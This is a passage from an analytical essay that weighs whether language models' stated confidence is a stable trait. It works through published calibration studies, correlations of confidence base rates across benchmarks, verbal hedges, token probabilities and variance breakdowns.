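Here $q_i(s)$ is the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, so each term is the chance of dying at exactly age $i$. The best possible guesses would average 56.8%. Ten of the 11 models came close, averaging at least 53%, so most of the error was in their confidence.

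| Radius | True probability (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6 | 34.2 | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 92.0 | 80.5 | −11.5 |

From the narrowest radius to the widest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46. The same models were overconfident on one version of a question and underconfident on another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that overconfidence is a fixed property of a model.

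Life tables are public, so some models may have memorised them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check all 8,261 replies for signs of specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% and none in 51%. The pattern remained when they kept only the replies with no such evidence.

### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the hard-easy effect too. Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, which is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, and this produces the effect even without a tendency towards overconfidence.

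A hypothetical model faces equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, but it correctly classifies questions as easy or hard only 75% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% on the questions it classifies as easy, and 45% on those it classifies as hard. If it reports these figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated.

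Now sort the questions by their real difficulty:

| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 67.5 | −22.5 |
| Hard | 30 | 52.5 | +22.5 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 0 |

This model would appear badly overconfident on a benchmark of hard questions and badly underconfident on one of easy questions, because the results would reflect the difficulty of the benchmark.

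More generally, let $p$ be the model's chance of being right on a group of questions, and suppose its mean confidence on that group is

$$\bar c(p)=\mu+w\,(p-\mu),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{overconfidence}=\bar c(p)-p=(1-w)(\mu-p)$$

The weight $w$ measures how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. With $w=1$ confidence equals accuracy, and with $w=0$ it stays at $\mu$ for every question. For values of $w$ in between, the model is overconfident when $p$ is below $\mu$ and underconfident when it is above. The invented model has $\mu=0.6$ and $w=0.25$. A straight line through the two LifeEval results above gives $w\approx0.56$ and $\mu\approx0.66$.

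In a comparison of two models with the same $\mu$ and $w$ but different skill, the weaker one will therefore look more overconfident.

But noise alone doesn't produce the average excess of nine points, because a calibrated model's errors cancel over all its questions, as they do in the table. Noise is also an odd explanation for LifeEval, where the prompt gives the radius and therefore how precise the guess has to be. There, $w$ is probably below 1 because the models adjust too little to that information.

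### Do the models keep their order?

There is a good defense of the trait view against these arguments. The hard-easy effect concerns overconfidence, whereas the trait concerns the confidence base rate, and the formula allows $\mu$ to differ between models. If all the models have the same $w$ and are equally accurate, a model with a higher $\mu$ than the rest will be more confident than them on every benchmark, hard or easy.

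But $w$ isn't the same for all of them. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty on LifeEval. Because the models' guesses were nearly optimal, this slope is roughly $1-w$. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. At the extremes, DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05, so its confidence followed difficulty almost perfectly, while Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and barely responded to difficulty at all. (Memorised tables may have helped DeepSeek-R1, but not Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a slope of 0.18 and almost no replies with strong evidence of memorisation.)

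When models differ in $w$, their confidence ranking can reverse without any change in $\mu$. Suppose two equally accurate models both have $\mu=0.66$, but one has $w=1$ and the other $w=0$. The unresponsive model is less confident on easy questions with $p=0.9$ (0.66 versus 0.90) but more confident on hard ones with $p=0.1$ (0.66 versus 0.10).

Claude Haiku 3 fits this description. It had the highest mean confidence of the 11 models on LifeEval (80%) and the lowest on the much easier SAT-EN (68%). Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest confidence on LifeEval (50%) and the highest on HaluEval (96%). The formula doesn't explain Sonnet 4's shift, since accuracy was similar on both sets. Something about judging a supplied answer seems to have made this model accept nearly everything.

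The same pattern appears across the study's 66 mean confidences, one for each combination of model and question set. The question set accounts for about 63% of their variance, which is consistent with the trait view. But the model accounts for only about 6%, and the remaining 30% depends on the particular combination of model and question set. This is strong evidence for task dependence, though newer models have since replaced the 11 in the study. The study also changed the format along with the subject, whereas Moran and Whiting used nearly the same yes-or-no question throughout. A trait could be easier to see when the format stays fixed.

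Reasoning models' calibration also varies by task, even though they were better calibrated on LifeEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.01 on the logic problems and 0.15 on true-or-false trivia, where its mean confidence was 99% and its accuracy was 85%. GPT-o3 had the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.15 on logic and 0.04 on trivia. It solved nearly all the logic problems but reported a mean confidence of only 82%.

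### One model, two behaviours

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) reports a sharper contrast within a single model. Oliveira tested eight models on five short tasks, two of which compare confidence with correctness on factual questions. In one, models answer 24 questions with a number, such as how many subway stations New York has, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In the other, they answer 12 questions, such as who won a certain Nobel Prize, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

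On the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely than any other model's did, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On the second, it gave 11 of its 12 answers a confidence of 100 and the other a confidence of 95. Eight answers were right according to the automatic marking, including the one given 95, so all four mistakes had a confidence of 100. A system that passed answers to a human when confidence fell below 80 would have caught none of them.

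Oliveira summarises the contrast as a 47-point gap between scores of 88 and 41, but that number deserves little weight. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the first is a rescaled correlation and the second is based on the Brier score. The second also includes penalties for nearly constant confidence, with thresholds set after seeing the data. And two of Flash's four mistakes were marking errors. The marking program rejected "Robert B. Laughlin" because the key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" because the key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting both as correct would raise Flash's score before penalties to about 83, close to the 88 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which might also gain from more lenient marking).

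The flat confidence does not depend on how the answers were scored. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Next 80B, each gave a single constant value for all 12 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied its confidence, averaging about 92 when it was right and 79 when it was wrong. The much larger BoolQ results from Michael and colleagues provide some independent support, with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaging 99.3% confidence on 2,503 trivia questions. The same model averaged only 60% on HaluEval and 64% on LifeEval, so its confidence is not close to 100% on every task.

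Oliveira calls the whole instrument exploratory. The plan required human raters to agree at least 90% of the time and to reach 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance. No task met both conditions. The 12-question task came closest, with 83% agreement and an alpha of 0.66, while the numerical task had 54% and 0.02. The correlation of 0.55 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.80. Oliveira repeated the test with identical questions, so the repeats show that the program is stable but not that Flash would behave the same way on a new set of facts.

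Even taken at face value, the result is about discrimination more than base rates. It shows that a model's confidence can separate its right and wrong answers on one task and fail to do so on another. A supporter of the trait view could point out that Flash might still rank high in average confidence on both. The two tasks differ in scale, type of answer, and questions, so the study can't identify which difference made Flash's confidence flat.

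### Stated confidence and token probabilities

If confidence is a trait of the whole model, it should appear however researchers measure it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this with 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the other options.

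They first averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt. Across these averages, stated confidence and token probability correlated at 0.48, but at least half of this apparent agreement comes from a difference between two kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models, which have not. Pooling two such groups produces a positive correlation even if there is none within either group. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

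Among instruction-tuned models, the kind that most people use, a model's average token probability does not predict its average stated confidence. This is evidence against a single disposition behind both, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation of zero would usually be. Instruction-tuned models often have token probabilities close to 1 and stated confidence close to the top of the scale. With so little variation in either measure, even a real relationship would be hard to detect.

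The two measures agreed even less on individual questions. Within each setting, their correlation averaged 0.135, so one accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. The correlation also depended on the task and the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from −0.09 on a test of cause and effect to 0.82 on a test of how concepts combine, and a different prompt template lowered the latter to 0.44. Two measures of a model's confidence on the same questions can therefore be nearly unrelated. These figures compare questions within a model, so they can't show whether the ranking of models stays the same.

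This objection to the trait view would not apply if each measure had its own trait. Models might differ consistently in stated confidence and, separately, in token probabilities. That would be a narrower claim than saying the whole model has one trait, because it would no longer hold across formats.

### Changes of wording

How much does it matter exactly how the question is put? Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the start of their prompts for three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, then averaged the results over eight tasks:

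| Text before the question | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to reflect the model's token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised confidence the most, but criticism and remarks about talking to a toaster also raised it. All three lowered the correlation between confidence and token probability. Directly asking the model for confidence that matched its token probabilities had no significant effect on confidence or the correlation.

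Examples in the prompt also affected the models' confidence scores. Researchers often show a model one or two sample answers with confidence scores to teach it the format. When Zhang and colleagues used very high sample scores, the models' own scores moved up towards 8 to 10. When they used two identical sample scores, the models' scores varied less. A benchmark's base rate can therefore depend partly on scores that researchers included only to illustrate the format.

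But tone has only a small effect. Even praise raised confidence by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale, or about four percentage points, whereas mean confidence in the 11-model study differed by 32 points between LifeEval and BoolQ.

Simply rewording the instruction matters even less. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the versions that led to an equivalent answer. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, so a typical rewording changed it by only one or two percentage points.

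This is evidence against the more extreme claim that stated confidence is just an artifact of phrasing. But confidence that hardly changes with phrasing can still be far more misleading on one dataset than on another. With the same method and models, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA.

The test also covers only cases where the instructions had the same meaning and the answer stayed the same. Kim and Kang replaced the text before a fixed answer and found that token-based scores can be much more sensitive to larger changes of context. The effects of praise and criticism are averaged over three models, so they don't show whether some models react more than others, a difference that would weaken the case that confidence is a trait of the model.

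### Words that change their meaning

Many people never see a confidence score and have to rely on words such as "probably" or "fairly certain". These words could be useful if a model used each one consistently, even if its usage was unusual. For example, a user could learn that one model's "perhaps" means about 80%.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested seven models on seven datasets to see whether phrases such as "fairly certain" indicate the same accuracy across datasets. They defined the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase's confidence for that model and dataset was about 65%. The researchers then used these values to predict accuracy on new questions. The average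 calibration error was 8 percentage points for questions from the same dataset and 18 for questions from a different one.

Much of this shift follows from accuracy. The confidence of a word correlated with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, at 0.76 on average. On easier datasets, a model's answers are more often right, including those containing "probably". This resembles a verbal form of the hard-easy effect, because the model doesn't change its wording enough to make up for the change in difficulty.

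If we only compare a model's uncertainty words with its accuracy, a word could always reflect the same inner state while only the model's success varies. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instead compared the words with an estimate of the model's own certainty. They had the model answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original sentence. If a model says "it is likely that the capital is X" and two of ten further answers contradict it, its estimated certainty is 0.8.

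They tested 13 models on 11 datasets and still found a shift. Predicting a model's certainty in new sentences from a word's average certainty gave a mean error of about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. So even the relationship between the words and the model's own certainty was unstable, although larger errors across datasets are partly expected when certainty itself varies with the task.

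The two studies appear to disagree about whether confidence words at least keep the same order across datasets, so that "certainly" always goes with more confidence than "probably". Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation between datasets of only 0.21, while Liu and Cohan found at least 0.68 for 11 of their 13 models. Liu and Cohan used a different measure of confidence. They also counted the absence of any hedge as a word in its own right, which made the order look more stable. Without this "no hedge" category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Most models seem to distinguish reliably between hedging and not hedging, but not between different hedges.

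This makes it risky to compare verbal base rates across benchmarks. A model might use "probably" in 40% of its answers on each of two benchmarks, yet the word may go with very different levels of certainty. The trait view could still be right, because these correlations compare words within a model. A model that hedges more than others on one dataset might do so on all of them, even if its hedges mean different things on different datasets.

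## What a correlation of confidence base rates can show

The main evidence that models keep their order of confidence across benchmarks is the median correlation of about 0.5 that Moran and Whiting report for 20 models. That figure covers only two of their six benchmarks, and 20 models from seven developers don't give a very precise estimate of a correlation. A second calculation, using the 11 models tested by Michael and colleagues, shows anything from strong consistency to none, depending on which question sets are included.

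### Ten pairs from two benchmarks

Three of the columns of yes-rates come from MATH and two come from SQuAD, so four of the ten pairs used to compute the median compare a benchmark with itself. Those four pairs show that a model gives similar replies to similar questions about the same problems, which is a much weaker result than consistency across benchmarks.

Same-benchmark correlations can also raise the median a lot. Suppose the four same-benchmark correlations were 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the six between MATH and SQuAD were 0.52, 0.48, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The median of all ten would be 0.50, but the median of the six cross-benchmark correlations, which are the relevant ones, would be 0.325.

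Moran and Whiting don't print the ten values, and the real ones may be more favorable than these. A median of 0.5 guarantees that at least one correlation between MATH and SQuAD is 0.5 or higher, since at most four of the five highest correlations can come from same-benchmark pairs.

Some of the six cross-benchmark pairs also compare confidence questions asked at different times, before the attempt on one benchmark and after the attempt on the other. Only two or three pairs use the same timing on both.

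The chart behind the figure has the same imbalance. Each model's five standardised scores are summarised by a box, and Moran and Whiting read tight boxes as a sign of stable confidence across benchmarks. With five values, a box normally runs from the second smallest to the second largest. If a model's three MATH scores are close together and its two SQuAD scores are far from them, one above and one below, the box covers only the MATH scores and looks tight.

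Moran and Whiting could have run a much better test, because all six benchmarks had the prospective probe. Six prospective columns would give fifteen pairs, each comparing two different benchmarks on nearly the same question. They don't explain why MMLU-Pro, LegalBench, OmniMath and SciCode are missing. They plot yes-rates against accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the axes have no numbers and the paper has no table of yes-rates, so readers can't work out the other correlations. They state that the project's release preserves every response, so anyone who has the release should be able to calculate them.

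### What a yes means

For the two SQuAD columns, the prompts in the paper's appendix ask whether the model can answer without the Wikipedia passage, and the reply goes into a field called "can_answer". A yes to these prompts therefore expresses confidence, although the column labels, "needs-context" and "context-necessary", suggest the opposite if taken literally.

Most likely, the labels are left over from an earlier version and "yes" means confident in every column. The chart's caption supports this, since it describes all five columns as confidence base rates. But Moran and Whiting don't state the coding, and the interpretation of the correlations depends on it. If "yes" meant "I need the passage", a positive correlation with MATH would show that models confident about mathematics are less confident about facts, or that some models answer yes to everything.

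The third MATH column, labeled "confidence-after-with-answer", is also puzzling because the paper lists only two probes for MATH and its appendix has prompts for only those two.

Moran and Whiting dropped a model from a benchmark if it couldn't keep to the required output format, but they didn't name the models or say how many they dropped, so some of the ten correlations may use fewer than 20 models. Missing replies can also bias base rates. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models failed to give readable confidence figures under particular versions of a prompt, and that pooling the versions would silently exclude roughly 20–25% of the stated confidences. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. Those replies may well have been among the least confident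 in the study.

### How precise is 0.5?

Even a clean correlation of 0.5 would be imprecise with 20 models. The usual interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which puts $r$ on a scale where its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-3}}$$

For $r=0.5$ and $K=20$, $z$ is 0.549, with a standard error of 0.243. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.07 to 1.02, which converts back to correlations between 0.07 and 0.77. The data are compatible both with a tendency too weak to be useful for predicting a model's confidence on a new benchmark and with one that accounts for most of the differences between models.

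That interval is for a single correlation, whereas 0.5 is the median of ten. Taking the median reduces noise somewhat, but much less than it would across ten separate studies, because all ten correlations use the same models.

Fisher's formula also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population, and they aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or a base architecture. Moran and Whiting also found that confidence clusters by developer. In the worst case, where models from one developer are interchangeable, their study has seven data points instead of 20, and the interval widens to between −0.41 and 0.91. The effective number of data points is presumably between seven and 20.

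*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which is about ability, adds that each model builds on earlier ones. Later models do better than early ones on everything, which inflates correlations in any sample that spans several years. The same could happen with confidence. If newer training methods generally make models more (or less) willing to say yes, release date alone would produce a correlation. Moran and Whiting could check for this by comparing models released around the same time.

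It isn't clear what population an interval would describe. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis needs a sample from a population of respondents, and that for language models the population is hard to define, let alone sample from. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent clusters of models treat their results as descriptions of the models they tested. On that advice, the correlation of 0.5 describes these 20 models, and the interval is a warning about how much the correlation might differ in another 20.

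More items wouldn't help much, because the error from sampling items is already small. A yes-rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 500 items and 1.6 points with 1,000. Random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2},\qquad R=1-\frac{p(1-p)/N}{s^2}$$

Here $p$ is a typical yes-rate, $N$ is the number of items, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed yes-rates across models. $R$ is the share of the variance in those yes-rates that isn't sampling error. Moran and Whiting don't publish $s$. If it is 20 percentage points, $R$ is 0.988 for a benchmark with 500 items and 0.994 for one with 1,000, so an observed correlation of 0.5 between the two implies a true one of about 0.505. If $s$ were 10 points, the true correlation would still be only 0.52.

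More models would help, and more developers would help most. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has a better sample in this respect, with 25 models from 17 developers. It ran each model 30 times but weighted the runs so that each model counted as one observation. For a correlation of 0.5, 25 independent models give an interval from 0.13 to 0.75, which is barely narrower than before. The main improvement is that the models are more plausibly independent when they come from 17 developers. Narrowing the interval to between 0.34 and 0.63 would take about 100 independent models.

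### A second case: eleven models

Michael and colleagues don't report how models' average confidence on one question set correlates with their confidence on another. They do publish every average, though, so the correlations are easy to calculate. These are the averages, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR | HaluEval | LifeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96 | 92 | 84 | 81 | 60 | 53 |
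| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92 | 92 | 83 | 71 | 96 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 90 | 84 | 68 | 67 | 89 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 61 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 87 | 73 | 64 | 67 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 60 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 93 | 89 | 97 | 60 | 64 |
| GPT-o3 | 83 | 83 | 76 | 82 | 54 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 92 | 79 | 86 | 76 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 95 | 86 | 90 | 64 | 72 |
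| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 95 | 86 | 89 | 71 | 60 |

And these are the Pearson correlations over the 11 models, calculated from the unrounded averages:

| | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT-EN | LSAT-AR | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.57 | | | | |
| SAT-EN | 0.54 | 0.89 | | | |
| LSAT-AR | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.84 | | |
| HaluEval | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.57 | |
| LifeEval | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.48 | −0.24 | 0.21 |

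The trait view fits the results well on BoolQ, SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, which contain ordinary trivia, science, reading and logic questions. All six correlations between these benchmarks are positive. Their median is 0.63, which is higher than Moran and Whiting's figure and includes no comparison of a benchmark with itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most confident model on three of the four benchmarks and the second most confident on the other, consistent with Moran and Whiting's finding about the Gemini family.

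HaluEval and LifeEval are exceptions, as each correlates negatively with all four of the other sets. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first on HaluEval and last on LifeEval. Across all six question sets, the median of the fifteen correlations is −0.13.

That median overstates the drop. Six correlations are 0.40 or higher and eight are below zero, and the median falls in the lower group. The mean is 0.12. If only one of the two additional sets is included with the original four, the median of the ten correlations is 0.47, whichever set it is. So a median can hide a split between tasks, and the 0.5 from Moran and Whiting could be hiding one too.

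One could reasonably argue for excluding HaluEval as an unusual task, since the model doesn't produce the answer it rates. LifeEval is harder to exclude, because the model does answer a question, and dropping it after seeing the correlations would be choosing the evidence to suit the theory. A trait that appears only on exam and trivia questions would also be much narrower than a trait of the whole model.

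A correlation across 11 models is even less precise than one across 20. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.89. That interval does not account for the models coming from only five developers.

### How much one model can matter

A single model can change these figures substantially. GPT-o3's average confidence is 9.9 points below the mean on BoolQ and 8.4 points below on SciQ. The product of those two deviations is 82.5, or 64% of the sum of products over all 11 models. Without GPT-o3, the correlation between BoolQ and SciQ falls from 0.57 to 0.28.

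But removing GPT-o3 isn't obviously right, since a trait of caution would make a model unusually cautious on both sets. One reason to suspect its result is that it ran at a temperature of 1, the only setting available, while the other models ran at zero. But temperature adds randomness to individual replies, and it seems unlikely to lower an average over hundreds of questions by eight or nine points.

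Correlating ranks instead of percentages is a less drastic option than removing an extreme model, because the model then counts only as last, however far it is from the others. The rank correlation between BoolQ and SciQ is 0.49 with GPT-o3 included. Removing GPT-o3 does not weaken every correlation. The one between SciQ and LSAT-AR rises from 0.69 to 0.84, and the median of the six rises from 0.63 to 0.66.

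### Rival explanations

Models could keep their order for reasons that have nothing to do with a general disposition towards confidence. For the four ordinary question sets, the published averages allow some simple checks:

| Calculation | Lowest of the six | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Controlling for accuracy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Without Google's models | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
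| Without Meta's models | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Probit scale | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Ability is the most obvious rival, because it does carry over from one benchmark to another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The check is a partial correlation, which removes whatever part of each base rate a straight line can predict from ability $a$:

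$$r_{12\cdot a}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1a}\,r_{2a}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1a}^2)(1-r_{2a}^2)}}$$

Ability would have to correlate at about 0.71 with both base rates to explain all of a correlation of 0.5 between them. Pareto AI's earlier results imply that ability correlates with the base rate on SQuAD at only about 0.17.

For the 11 models, with ability measured as mean accuracy on the four sets, the median rises from 0.63 to 0.70. Accuracy on LSAT-AR dominates that mean because it ranges from 29% to 97%, but standardising accuracy on each set before averaging also gives 0.70. Across models, confidence and accuracy correlate at 0.65 on the logic problems but at −0.15 on SciQ, so ability can hardly explain the link between confidence on SciQ and confidence elsewhere. This is the best result for the trait view in the calculation, though 11 models are too few to rule out a moderate contribution from ability.

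One company's models can also create a correlation that doesn't exist among the rest if they are all very confident. Leaving out one developer at a time gives medians between 0.54 and 0.78, so no single company is responsible for the overall result. Individual correlations are less robust. Without Google's two models, the correlation between BoolQ and LSAT-AR drops from 0.40 to 0.06, and the one between BoolQ and SAT-EN drops from 0.54 to 0.26.

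A developer effect also differs from a simple confound like ability, because it can cause a real general tendency. If Google trains its models in a way that makes them confident about everything, each of those models does have a general tendency toward confidence. Leaving out a family tests how well the result holds among the other families, but it can't show that the omitted family's tendency is spurious.

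The format of the answer may matter more. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models were told to give a probability for every option and make the total 1. On BoolQ, they gave only the probability that their answer was right. The three correlations among SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR average 0.81, while the three between those sets and BoolQ average 0.50. Part of the consistency could therefore come from how each model spreads probability across options, for example by always leaving a few per cent for each rejected option.

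Sharing a format isn't enough to produce consistency, though. BoolQ, HaluEval and LifeEval all asked for a single probability, and the correlations among them are −0.13, −0.13 and 0.21. Since each set covered one subject and used one format, the study can't separate the effects of subject and format. That would require asking the same questions in both formats.

Moran and Whiting's uniform yes-or-no question has the opposite weakness, because a model that tends to answer yes to anything would look confident on every benchmark. The standard remedy is to reverse the wording of half the items, for example by asking whether the model would need help. A confident model should then answer no, while one that tends to answer yes regardless would still do so. The 25-model study used a similar method when people rated samples of model output, randomising whether each statement had forward or reversed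 wording.

Last, base rates can hit a ceiling. If one model answers yes to 98% of items and another to 99.8%, their base rates look nearly identical, but in the threshold model described earlier their thresholds are 2.05 and 2.88. That difference is about as large as the one between base rates of 50% and 80%. On an easy benchmark, crowding near 100% can distort a correlation in either direction. Converting each rate to a threshold with the inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ (the probit scale) spreads the models out again.

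For the 11 models, this raises the median only from 0.63 to 0.66. It has a larger effect on the correlation between BoolQ and LSAT-AR, the two sets on which some models average 99% or higher, which rises from 0.40 to 0.59. Moran and Whiting could easily have made the same check, since their factor analysis had already produced the thresholds.

### What a variance breakdown adds

Pearson's $r$ compares two benchmarks at a time, whereas an intraclass correlation (ICC) handles all the benchmarks together. The ICC is the share of variance that comes from differences between the units being measured. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim et al., 2025) uses it to separate differences between queries from an agent's inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same query. The units there are queries, but in a study of confidence they are models, and each benchmark is another measurement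 of the same model.

Base rates split in the same way as the thresholds earlier, into a benchmark effect, a general model effect and a remainder peculiar to one model on one benchmark, with variances $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$. There are two useful versions of the ICC:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}\qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}}=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

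The consistency version measures whether models keep their distances from one another, while the agreement version measures absolute consistency.

With $B$ benchmarks, the first can be estimated from two mean squares, one for differences between models ($MS_g$) and one for the remainder ($MS_s$). On the four ordinary question sets these are 165.9 and 29.8, in squared percentage points:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}}=\frac{MS_g-MS_s}{MS_g+(B-1)MS_s}=\frac{165.9-29.8}{165.9+3\times 29.8}=0.53$$

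The agreement ICC is 0.39. The consistency ICC is lower than the median correlation of 0.63, partly because it is calculated from the raw percentages. Models differ far more on LSAT-AR, where their averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, than on SciQ, where it is 4 points. A constant effect for each model cannot match both spreads. Standardising each set first makes the consistency ICC equal to the mean of the six correlations, 0.65.

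Unlike a correlation, the components also have a size in percentage points. On these four sets, the general part of a model's confidence has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and the part specific to one model on one set has a standard deviation of 5.5. A model's general tendency is therefore large enough to be useful on these sets, but its confidence on each new set typically differs from that tendency by about as much.

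With all six sets, the ICC drops to 0.00. Its 95% interval is −0.10 to 0.28, compared with 0.23 to 0.81 for the four. In the earlier breakdown of the 66 averages, the model accounted for about 6% of the variance. That is about the share we would expect if models had no general tendency, because the 11 models' averages over six sets will always differ a little by chance.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to leaderboards, with the model as the object of measurement. Only components that change the contrasts between models count as error, and averaging over more conditions shrinks them. For confidence, the reliability of a model's average over $B$ benchmarks is

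$$G=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2/B}$$

On the four ordinary sets, $G$ is 0.82, so a model's average over the four is a fairly good guide to how it compares with other models on similar sets, even though any one set is a mediocre guide. On all six sets, $G$ is 0.02. Adding more benchmarks this varied would help little unless models had some general tendency for the benchmarks to measure.

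Like the correlations, these breakdowns are limited by the small number of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) broke down the variance in safety scores for five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model that manages its prompts and tools). The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, and $G$ was 0.251. Resampling the five models gave a 95% interval for $G$ of 0 to 0.879. The researchers projected that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise $G$ to 0.51, but that projection is subject to the same uncertainty because it is based on the same five models.

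## Whether calibration is as consistent as confidence

Steady confidence makes for unsteady calibration wherever accuracy varies, and GPT-4o is a clear case in the tables of Michael and colleagues:

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic) | 36 | 86 | +50 |
| BoolQ (trivia) | 85 | 93 | +8 |
| SciQ (science) | 97 | 92 | −5 |
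| SAT-EN (reading) | 93 | 79 | −14 |

GPT-4o's confidence varies by 14 points across the four sets, while its accuracy varies by 61. The model would appear underconfident if tested only on reading, but very overconfident if tested only on logic.

Most of the swing comes from one set of 86 logic problems, but the sign changes even without them, as it did for 12 of the 16 models in *LADDER*.

### Who is most overconfident?

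None of this stops models from keeping their order. Every model could be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the same models at the top of the list each time. These are the correlations over the 11 models in the same tables, for overconfidence and for ECE:

| Pair of question sets | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ and SciQ | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| BoolQ and SAT-EN | 0.67 | −0.62 |
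| BoolQ and LSAT-AR | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| SciQ and SAT-EN | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SciQ and LSAT-AR | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| SAT-EN and LSAT-AR | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.57 | 0.03 |

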